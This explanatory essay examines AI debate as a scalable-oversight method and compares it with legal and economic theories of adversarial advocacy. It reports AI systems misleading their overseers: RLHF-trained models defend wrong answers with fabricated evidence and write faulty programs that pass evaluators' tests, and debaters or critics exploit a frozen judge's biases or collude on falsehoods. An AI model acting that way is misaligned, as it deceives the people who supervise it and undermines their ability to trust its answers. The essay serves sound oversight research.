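# AI debate as oversight: can a judge rely on debaters who are trained to win?

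## How AI debate works and what each party wants from it

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, the field concerned with supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. It is meant for questions the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the developer rewards each system for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while they worked at OpenAI. Christiano had been looking for ways to split hard questions into easier ones, and Irving describes debate as a variant of that scheme in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Debate is still mainly a research topic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes it as a promising way to train models and lists the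 exploitation of judges as an open problem.

That problem arises from how debate divides the work. The judge needs a true verdict and would like to reach it by weighing what matters on both sides, but a debater's reward depends only on which side the judge picks.

### Answers that only look right

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, the developer fits a reward model to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, both get the same reward, and the wrong answer is often easier to produce.

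Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: correctness, the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the automatic proxy for that rating which training optimises. They trained one small model on reading comprehension and another on programming, then paid people to check the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on reading, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely changed. With the reward model built for the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Although nobody had instructed them to mislead, the trained models defended wrong answers with selected or fabricated evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The models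 were small and the evaluators hurried, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems, but the same thing can happen whenever a rater makes systematic errors and a model is able to find them.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models the supervisor's true preferences as a function *f* that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. Some functions of this kind have answers that are easy to check. For example, an AI system that claims a logical formula has a solution can provide the solution, and anyone can substitute it into the formula. There is no similar check for a research plan or a summary of a long document.

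Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip in a robot's body, but they recognise success when they see it. Tasks that require still more help have answers whose flaws a person would miss unless somebody pointed them out. These objections may themselves be mistaken, so somebody must check them too. In a debate, the debaters continue exchanging objections and replies for as long as necessary. By an analogy from complexity theory, debate between ideal players could settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

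### The game of 2018

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The verdict becomes the reward. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum: one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

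The judge also needs a standard for choosing the winner, and the paper suggests picking the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The debaters learn by self-play, competing against copies of themselves as Go and chess programs have done.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies will usually meet an opponent able to expose it, and training will steer both away from lying. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone). They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

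"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing about where someone should go on holiday. The first debater answers "Alaska", and the judge doesn't know whether anywhere else is better. The second answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, so the judge now favours Bali. The first replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali leads again. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge felt sure after the second statement and again after the third, and both times the next fact changed the verdict.

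If the first debater had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", it should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and the rules treat a change of answer as an admission of defeat. The debaters also leave out relevant facts, such as that the beaches are nicer in Bali, that Alaska is pleasant in summer and that it is currently February. A sensible holidaymaker would want to consider all of these. The judge sees only one line of argument from a large tree of possible ones, and must treat it as evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where an amateur can learn something about which of two strong players is better from a single game, even without being able to evaluate the moves. The inference depends on the debaters arguing well, because if one of them fails to refute a point it could have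 refuted, the line the judge saw is a poor guide to the rest of the tree.

In the paper's one experiment, debaters reveal pixels instead of making arguments. The judge is an image classifier, trained beforehand to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, which it does with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters see the whole image. One names the true digit, the other commits to a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels. After six pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. The result is encouraging, but the setting favours honesty because debaters cannot reveal a false pixel, whereas they could write a false sentence. When the pixels were random, the judge's errors were spread more or less across all the digits. In the debates they clustered on 8 and 9, where the dishonest debater, by searching through possible games, had found the judge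 and the rules weakest. This is probably because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the dark gap that proves a digit is not an 8.

### Different aims, and a judge that stays the same

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, wrote the parties' aims down as scoring rules for human players. At the end of a debate the judge gives a probability *p* that the correct answer is correct. The judge's score is

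log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. A judge maximises this score on average by reporting its honest belief and by stopping when another round would teach it too little. A debater's score is log₂(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the judge finally gives to *that debater's* answer. Take a debate that the judge prolonged twice and left 80% sure of the truth. The judge scores −0.42, the debater on the right side −0.32 and the debater on the wrong side −2.32. If the wrong side had persuaded the judge to the same degree, it would have collected the −0.32 and the judge would have fallen to −2.42. Truth appears in the judge's formula and nowhere in the debaters'.

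Saying that an AI debater "wants" the verdict is shorthand for the fact that training strengthens whatever behaviour won verdicts, whether or not the model has anything like a wish. In most training runs the judge is frozen, meaning the developer does not update it while the debaters learn. Irving and colleagues froze theirs because training a judge alongside the debaters would require knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker, frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the next.

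A frozen judge's aim therefore cannot drift. The arguments put before it do. A judge may be right about nearly all the arguments it would ordinarily meet and still do badly on arguments that survived training because they moved it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple way to write this. The judge's score for an answer is a sum,

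score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias covers such things as a weakness for long or self-assured answers. Noise favours no strategy in particular, and a developer can average much of it away; Kenton and Janzer's team sampled each verdict eight times and used the mean. Averaging leaves the bias where it was. Reward hacking, in these terms, is optimisation that piles up on the bias while true quality stagnates or falls. When the score comes from a judge, the specific name is judge hacking: winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

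Debate rewards a second system for pointing out when the first is exploiting the judge. But the second system, like the first, is rewarded for winning, so it can exploit the same judge in the opposite direction. Irving and colleagues considered removing the conflict between the debaters by rewarding both whenever both are honest. They rejected the idea because the judge has no prior definition of honesty to apply, so the debaters could collude on false statements that agree with each other. The design keeps the debaters' aims opposed so that each has a reason to expose the other.

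### Training a model or settling a question

Debate can be used to make a decision or to train a model. Someone with a decision to make can ask two models to argue it out, read the exchange and decide, without using the verdict to train the debaters. The 2018 proposal instead uses verdicts from many thousands of debates as rewards to shape the model. After training, the developer can skip the argument and the judging, and the model just states its answer, as in step 2 of the game. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, presents debate as a source of training signal for complicated goals, with no guarantee that the resulting behaviour will hold up in unfamiliar situations.

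If a verdict is used only once, a mistake spoils one decision. If it is used in training, a mistake affects what the model learns. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer is worse for training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is good enough, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the model had earned.

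Most experiments have tested debate without training any of the models, because training is expensive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that they were using untrained debaters as a proxy, and noted that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged. An untrained debater has had no chance to learn what misleads the judge, so good results with such debaters don't show that a judge can rely on debaters trained to win. Systems in which several copies of a model discuss a problem and take a majority vote are often also called debate, but they are even further from the 2018 proposal because they have no judge to persuade.

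### Who chooses the sides

In the 2018 game, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a position it believes is false. In this respect the game differs from a court, although OpenAI's post likens the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury.

In many later experiments, debaters no longer chose their own answers. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned one debater the correct answer to a reading question and the other an incorrect one. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes the judge's errors easy to count. But it also means that one debater always argues for a falsehood, and that the experiment can't test whether the debaters' answers improve, since the experimenter chose them.

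The other common arrangement has unequal roles, in which a proposer gives its own answer and a critic responds to it (some papers call them Alice and Bob). What the critic gains by being honest depends on the rules. In the 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind, the proposer's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six votes out of eight went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic could say anything, but conceding when the proposer was right earned it nothing. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the answer, and allowed both parties to win or both to lose, which makes their critic more of a checker than an advocate. Kenton and Siegel's "open debate" lies between these arrangements, with one debater arguing for the answer it would have given anyway and the other required to oppose it.

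Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert is deliberately rather than accidentally dishonest. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, because no developer would instruct a model to argue for falsehoods half the time. Open consultancy is a fairer baseline because the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

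The nearest equivalent in current practice is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In the simplest version, the judge sees a question and an answer and gives a score. Elasky and colleagues order the formats by how much the judge sees: the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence, or both of these with an independent critic's view. RLAIF is inexpensive and works for tasks that have no answer key, but it does not reduce the supervisor's difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), report that AI judges struggle to assess correctness without a reference answer when they could not have answered the question themselves.

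### Two kinds of accuracy

Researchers report two measures of success. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right, regardless of the verdict. The two can differ widely, as made-up figures for 100 answers show.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Proposer accuracy | Judge accuracy | Answers accepted | Correlation of verdict with truth |
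|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 60% | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% | 58% | 42% | 0.32 |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 53 of 55 | 9 of 45 | 55% | 62% | 89% | 0.26 |
| Judge accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, the critic has learned to talk the judge out of right answers. The verdicts are much worse than before training, but the proposer has still improved, because it learns from the difference between how often right and wrong answers win. Before training, right answers won 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%, a gap of 50 points. Against this critic, the figures are 50% and 10%. The judge is harsher on both, but the gap is still 40 points. Kenton and Janzer's team describe this pattern in the training runs of Wells and colleagues (2026), where the proposer's accuracy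 rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

The third row shows the opposite failure. A right answer wins 96% of the time and a wrong one 80%, so the proposer gains little by being right. In the last row, judge accuracy is the highest in the table even though the judge exercises no judgement, because the proposer is usually right. For that reason, Kenton and colleagues, in the 2026 work, track the Matthews correlation coefficient (final column), which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they bear no relation to it. They count a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking.

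Someone who relies on the verdict needs an accurate judge. A developer who will release only the proposer's answers can tolerate an inaccurate judge as long as the answers keep improving. Both need an answer key to measure the accuracy they care about, but people want debate for tasks that don't have one. A developer can always see the share of answers that the judge accepts. In the third row, that share rises from 60% to 89%, but a successful training run would also show a rise like this.

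## When one-sided advocates can inform a neutral judge

Long before anyone proposed debate between AI systems, lawyers and economists disagreed about whether a neutral judge learns more from two advocates paid to argue opposite sides or from one investigator trying to find out what happened.

### Two ways to run a trial

In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall defended the adversary system in a report for a joint conference of American practitioners and law schools. They argued that a judge who investigates alone needs a theory of the case to know what to ask. The judge sees a familiar pattern early, gives it the usual label, and then takes everything that comes later as confirmation. Fuller called this the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Two opposed advocates keep the judge considering two readings of the case until all the evidence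 is in.

*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, by the comparative lawyer Damaska (1975), contrasts the adversary trial with the alternative, the inquisitorial trial of continental Europe. Before a continental trial, the judge receives a file summarising what each witness knows. The judge lets each witness tell the story freely, then asks most of the questions and leaves the parties to fill gaps. Nobody may coach a witness in this system. In an adversary trial, each side calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing with them, and the other side cross-examines. The judge has no file, hears two one-sided accounts in turn, and can interrupt only sparingly.

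Damaska agreed with Fuller about the danger of the file. A judge who has read it arrives with a hypothesis, asks questions based on it, and listens more readily to answers that fit. But he thought the adversary trial had drawbacks that its admirers seldom mention. Evidence may never come out if one side, or sometimes both, would rather not discuss it. A coached witness fills gaps in memory with what the lawyer seems to hope for, and later sincerely remembers it that way. Cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful as easily as it exposes a lie. The passive judge may never get to ask the question that would have settled the case. Damaska guessed that the inquisitorial court receives somewhat more information overall, though it may be less reliable.

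### Testing the two systems on students

The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind tested Fuller's claim in 1972. Students acting as judges heard fifty short statements about a tavern brawl. Half suggested that the defendant had used justified force in self-defence, and half suggested the opposite. Some judges heard two speakers, one for each side, and others heard a single speaker read out both sets. The researchers had led half of the judges to expect a guilty defendant. Those judges convicted more often after hearing the single speaker, but the number of speakers made no significant difference among judges without that expectation.

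So opposed speakers did counteract a prejudice, as Fuller had predicted. But Damaska pointed out that the experiment supplied no correct answer to the question of whether the force was lawful, so it could not show whether the speakers brought the judges closer to the truth. The judges who overcame their bias may have been wrong. A procedure that prevents false convictions may also produce more errors in total, if it lets enough guilty people go. Damaska also objected that the judges took every statement as true. They never had to decide which witness to believe, and what they heard was closer to a pair of closing speeches than to the presentation of evidence.

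The same three researchers then studied the lawyers instead of the judge. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students prepared a similar case. They had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each fact, and then chose which ones to send to the court. Half were told to win for a client, and believed that part of their pay depended on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters set the share of facts on sale that favoured the client at 25%, 50% or 75%.

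Partisan lawyers investigated harder than neutral ones only when their case was weak, although defenders of the adversary system had claimed this of partisans in general. With a weak case, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral lawyers passed on roughly the same mix of favorable and unfavorable facts they had found.

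The mix of evidence the court received depended on which kinds of lawyers faced each other. When the evidence was evenly split, two partisan lawyers gave the court an even mix, because each supplied what the other left out. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the court received a 60–40 mix from the same evidence. When the evidence ran 25–75 against one side, two partisans gave the court a mix of about 36–64, because the lawyer for the weaker side had searched harder. The court received between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement.

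Lind and colleagues regard the tilt towards the weaker side as a safeguard, because the first facts that lawyers find may be unrepresentative by chance, and the weaker side's extra investigation then corrects for this. They also concede that if the first facts were representative, the court sees a strong case as weaker than it is. The judge cannot tell from the procedure which of these has happened. Nobody in the experiment gave a verdict, so it measured the material put before the court but not how a judge would have interpreted it.

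Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) find a tilt in the same direction in theoretical work where each party offers the court an interpretation of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. Unless the court can tell perfectly which interpretation fits better, its decisions lean towards the party with the more extreme and less likely one.

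Partisanship may also mislead the partisan. In the 1973 experiment, partisans who faced another partisan revealed slightly more damaging facts than those who faced a neutral lawyer, and Lind and colleagues suspected that these partisans had misread some of the facts as helpful. *The Adversarial Bias*, a 2025 review article, argues more broadly that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe about their own case. Lawyers biased in this way give poor advice on when to give in.

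### How silence gives a party away

Economists simplified the problem by assuming that a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. That assumption alone makes silence informative, as a made-up case shows.

A judge must decide what a builder owes for a leaking roof. The builder has a surveyor's report that puts the damage at £0, £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 or £40,000. The judge has not seen the report and considers the five figures equally likely. The builder can show her the report or withhold it. She then orders the builder to pay the amount of damage she expects.

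If the builder keeps quiet, a trusting judge awards the average of the five figures, £20,000, so a builder whose report says £30,000 or £40,000 will keep quiet to save money. A sceptical judge realises that a builder with a report of £0 or £10,000 would have produced it, and so awards the average of the other three figures, £30,000. A builder with a £20,000 report then does better to produce it. That leaves £30,000 and £40,000, which average £35,000, so a builder with a £30,000 report produces it too. Only the £40,000 report remains, and hiding it gains the builder nothing, because the judge now awards £40,000 if the builder keeps quiet. Economists call this process unravelling.

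| The report says | Trusting judge, builder alone | Sceptical judge, builder alone | Trusting judge, homeowner has a copy | Sceptical judge, half of builders have no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| £30,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £24,300 |
| £40,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £24,300 |

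In the fourth column, the homeowner, who wants a high award, also has a copy of the report. The homeowner produces it whenever the damage exceeds £20,000, and the builder produces it whenever the damage is lower. If neither produces it, the damage is exactly £20,000, which is what the trusting judge awards when she sees no report. She therefore always awards the right amount, even though she doesn't consider either party's motives.

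This is the central result of Milgrom and Roberts (1986), *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the relevant facts might be and what the parties want may not need the parties to compete. A judge without that knowledge and sophistication can rely on competition instead if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, competition alone is generally not enough for an unsophisticated judge. For instance, if the homeowner and the builder had both ignored the planning rules, neither would produce a report that mentioned the breach, so a trusting judge would learn no more about it from hearing both than from hearing one.

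In the last column, silence can be innocent because half of all builders never had a survey done and cannot prove it. Among ten typical builders, five have no report and face average damage of £20,000, and two are hiding reports of £30,000 and £40,000. The judge's best estimate for a silent builder is therefore (5 × £20,000 + £30,000 + £40,000) ÷ 7, or about £24,300. The judge's scepticism is no longer enough to make builders disclose bad reports. The builder with the £40,000 report saves almost £16,000 by hiding it, and the builders without a report pay £4,300 too much on average.

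### Paying people to look

In the roof case the evidence already exists, but usually somebody has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two people assigned to argue opposite sides may do that more cheaply than one neutral investigator. The mechanism is easiest to see with invented figures.

A ministry may keep its present policy, switch to option A or switch to option B. It switches if it has evidence for only one option, and keeps its present policy if it has evidence for both or neither. Looking for evidence for either option costs the searcher £1,200 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The ministry can't see how hard anyone worked, so it ties pay to the decision.

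Suppose the ministry hires one investigator to look into both options, with a bonus if the policy changes. If the investigator looks into only one, the policy changes 40% of the time. Looking into the second as well raises this to only 48%, because the second search often turns up evidence that cancels out the first. The second search takes £1,200 worth of effort, so the bonus has to be £15,000 for the extra eight percentage points to justify it. The ministry can then expect to pay £7,200 for £2,400 worth of work. A bonus for keeping the present policy would not help, since the investigator could earn it without investigating anything.

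Now suppose the ministry hires an advocate for each option and pays a bonus to the one whose option it adopts. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (a 40% chance of finding evidence, times a 60% chance that the other finds none), and one who does not search never wins. A bonus of £5,000 is enough to make both search, and the expected bill falls to £2,400. The advocates are also more honest with what they find. A single investigator who finds evidence for both options can earn the bonus by hiding the evidence for one of them. Two advocates each hand over everything that helps their own option, so the ministry sees the evidence for both.

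The ministry's difficulty comes from paying by results. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that pay for information directly, and argues that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents and that the decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to other arrangements.

Evidence that is easy to obtain can still be hard to combine. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that each party submits its most favourable piece and the court works from those two extremes, whereas an inquisitor takes the average of a neutral sample. They find that neither method is always better. If the evidence is spread evenly between fixed limits, the two extremes locate the middle more accurately than the average does. But if an occasional piece is wildly off, the party it favours will submit it, so the average is safer.

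### When one side knows more

Real parties are seldom equally well informed. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares a procedure in which an arbitrator hears both parties with one in which the arbitrator investigates. Even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because it lets the arbitrator place the burden of proof where it is most useful.

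In a simplified version of the argument, an employee claims unpaid overtime and the employer keeps the time sheets. Each is equally likely to be right. When the employer is right, it can prove so 90% of the time, while an employee who is right can prove it only 30% of the time. In 100 such disputes, someone produces proof in 60. Of the other 40, the employee is right in 35 and the employer in 5. The arbitrator should therefore find for the employee whenever neither side produces proof, and will be wrong in only 5 of the 100 cases. A neutral investigator who finds the proof 60% of the time, whichever party is right, must guess in the remaining 40 cases and gets about 20 wrong.

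The arbitrator does better by knowing which side's silence is suspicious. If both parties could prove a good case 60% of the time, silence would carry no information and the two procedures would do equally well in this example. An arbitrator who misjudged which side was better informed and put the burden of proof on the employee would be wrong in 35 cases, far worse than the investigator. A judge can therefore make use of the parties' unequal information, but only by knowing roughly how unequal it is.

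### Arguing to win within shared rules

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sort conversations into types by how they begin, what the conversation as a whole is for, and what each participant wants. An inquiry begins with a gap in knowledge. The participants all want to establish what is true, or that it can't be established, and they build on statements they have all accepted. A persuasion dialogue begins with a conflict of opinion, and each participant tries to persuade the other by arguing from premises the other accepts. The dialogue as a whole is meant to resolve the conflict, and it can do so even if each participant is only trying to win the other over.

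In these terms, the developer uses AI debate as an inquiry, while the debaters conduct it as persuasion. Walton and Krabbe also describe the harm done when a conversation shifts unnoticed from one type to another, as when a salesman poses as an adviser. In an inquiry, a listener can reasonably assume that anything left unmentioned was unimportant. A judge who assumes this about what an advocate leaves out makes the same mistake as the trusting judge in the roof case.

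Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser examined arguers' wish to win in *Strategic Maneuvering* (2002). They started from a model of reasonable discussion with a set of rules. Arguers may not prevent the other side from raising doubts or attack a position it never took. They must defend their claims when asked and give up any claim whose defence fails. Within these limits, they are free to dwell on the most favourable topics, appeal to the audience and choose effective words. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call this strategic manoeuvring. On their account, it becomes fallacious only when it breaks a rule, so one-sidedness is not in itself unreasonable.

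The account has two gaps when applied to advocates before a judge. First, its rules mostly govern how people must respond to a challenge, and none of them makes an arguer volunteer the best objection to its own case, so someone else has to think of it. Second, it relies on the losing side to admit defeat, which a lawyer addressing a jury has no reason to do. The judge must enforce the rules instead, and an advocate who cares just about winning will follow them only to the extent that breaking them loses verdicts. In the 2018 game, for example, a debater who switches from Bali to Hawaii loses, and this rule works because anyone can see the switch.

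### What has to be in place

The case for one-sided advocates depends on four conditions: the advocates have opposed interests, the judge can check the evidence, the two sides have comparable skill and access, and the judge draws the right inference from an advocate's silence. Courts and AI debate designs both meet these conditions unevenly.

Opposed interests are the easiest condition to arrange. Litigants may both want to avoid a subject that would embarrass them, damage their reputations or raise their costs. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no such shared interests. But if the experimenter assigns the answers, they can both be wrong, and then neither debater gains by producing the evidence for a third answer.

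Checking is harder in a written debate because debaters can forge evidence, which the roof example and the 2018 pixel experiment rule out. In economic models where misreporting is possible but costly, two equally informed opponents may convey only part of what they know to the judge. Opposition still helps somewhat. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, by Emons and Fluet, describes a setting in which a party exaggerates less when the other side also testifies. Even true evidence can mislead if a party may show only three pages out of thirty, and formal models of AI debate have begun to include such omissions.

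*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial trial always delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost than the inquisitorial trial. But the paper adds that the inquisitorial trial may still be preferable, because the state controls what it spends on investigation, while under adversarial rules the parties' wealth limits the search for evidence and may produce large inequalities. Self-play removes the inequality of means, since copies of one model argue both sides, but one case may still be easier to argue than the other.

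The judge's hardest task is inferring something from a debater's silence. The sceptical judge in the roof case had to reason through several rounds of what a self-interested builder would do, and the arbitrator in the overtime case had to know who kept the time sheets. A frozen AI judge does not become more suspicious as the debaters get better at leaving things out.

How much an informant's loyalty matters depends on how well these conditions hold. If only the builder with the £40,000 report keeps quiet, the judge learns everything, and a builder who sincerely wanted a fair award could tell her nothing more. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* generalises this. The decision-maker has no reason to prefer the more loyal of two informants when silence occurs only at the very end of the scale, but she strictly prefers the loyal one when silence covers a range of cases. The judge who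 cannot tell a hidden report from a missing one is in the second position, since a builder who shared her aim would hand the report over. Rules can replace a shared aim to the extent that they bring out what a loyal informant would have volunteered.

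## Why honesty is supposed to win, and the arguments nobody can check

AI debate counters omissions mainly through the right of reply. A debater may leave out whatever hurts its case, but its opponent speaks next and gains by pointing it out. A debater that expects the best possible reply therefore has to choose the answer that can best withstand it.

Debate could favour honesty, as in this example with made-up figures. A proposer can give a true answer or a more attractive false one. If nobody replies, the judge accepts the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 90% of the time, so a consultant rewarded for acceptance learns to give the false one. If a critic replies, its strongest reply lowers acceptance to 60% for the true answer and 20% for the false one. Because the judge now decides after hearing that reply, the proposer does best by telling the truth, which wins 60% of its debates.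 The critic does best by making the strongest reply, which wins the other 40%. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

The rules don't guarantee these figures. If the strongest reply to the false answer only cut acceptance to 65%, the false answer would earn the proposer more reward than the true one, and training would teach the proposer to lie. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie amounts to saying that the judge will accept the true answer more often than the false one after hearing the strongest reply to each.

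In a longer debate, the proposer can answer the critic's reply, so the reply also counts only as far as it withstands the strongest answer. Finding the best opening move means reasoning backwards from the last statement, which the judge must check without further help from the debaters.

### Settling a large question with one small check

A toy example comes from Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019. A proposer claims that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20. In fact there are 8. The rules make the proposer support its total with a claim about each half of the range, and then divide whichever half the critic attacks:

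- There are 5 primes from 1 to 10.
  - There are 3 from 1 to 5.
  - There are 2 from 6 to 10.
- There are 4 primes from 11 to 20.

The judge can see that 5 and 4 make 9, so if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. The critic attacks the first half. The proposer divides it into 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and the critic attacks the 2. The judge looks at the five numbers from 6 to 10, finds that 7 is the only prime among them, and rules for the critic. The judge has done two additions and never looked at the numbers from 11 to 20. A proposer that had said 8 at the start could have defended every branch with true claims.

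Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes in far larger ranges. Twenty halvings reduce a range of about a million numbers to one number, and thirty are enough for a billion. The judge does one addition per round and, at the end, tests whether the one remaining number is prime.

Disputes about practical work can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

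### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how difficult a question debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, which is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such programs count as efficient, whereas an exponential-time program may need twice as many steps for each symbol added to the question.

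A judge working alone can settle the questions in the class P, which are those an efficient program can answer. If one AI system may offer a proof for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. With a critic, the condition for a "yes" becomes that the proposer has a statement to which no reply succeeds. Each further turn adds another layer:

there is a statement *x*₁ such that, for every reply *x*₂, there is a statement *x*₃ … such that the judge accepts.

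If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether a player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question as a game of alternating moves. They believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

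The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge evaluates the last claim correctly, and that both sides play optimally. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The critic always knows which half of a false claim to attack because it is assumed to have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this assumption too strong.

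Even a small final claim can be hard for a judge to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. A debater names the first mistake, thereby accepting everything before it. The judge may then be able to decide whether that one line follows from the previous ones without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical without its opponent pointing out the flaw. A judge's biases could also spoil the final check. And some questions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, whereas a debate follows one line of argument at a time.

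Training reaches optimal play only approximately, if at all. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent training from stabilizing. In this cycle, both debaters become honest and lose the ability to spot lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then returns to lying and wins for a while. A debater that is likely to lose also has an incentive to risk a misleading argument, because training penalizes a narrow defeat as much as a heavy one.

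Two debaters can settle a dispute about a long simulation by repeatedly halving it until they disagree about a single step, but this works only if each step has one correct result. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest proposer can choose the random results so that every step looks plausible even though the overall outcome is extremely unlikely.

### What the image experiment tested

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters played closer to optimally than trained debaters usually do. They had no training, but before each move they searched 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. The table shows how often the judge was right.

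| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, both claims fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

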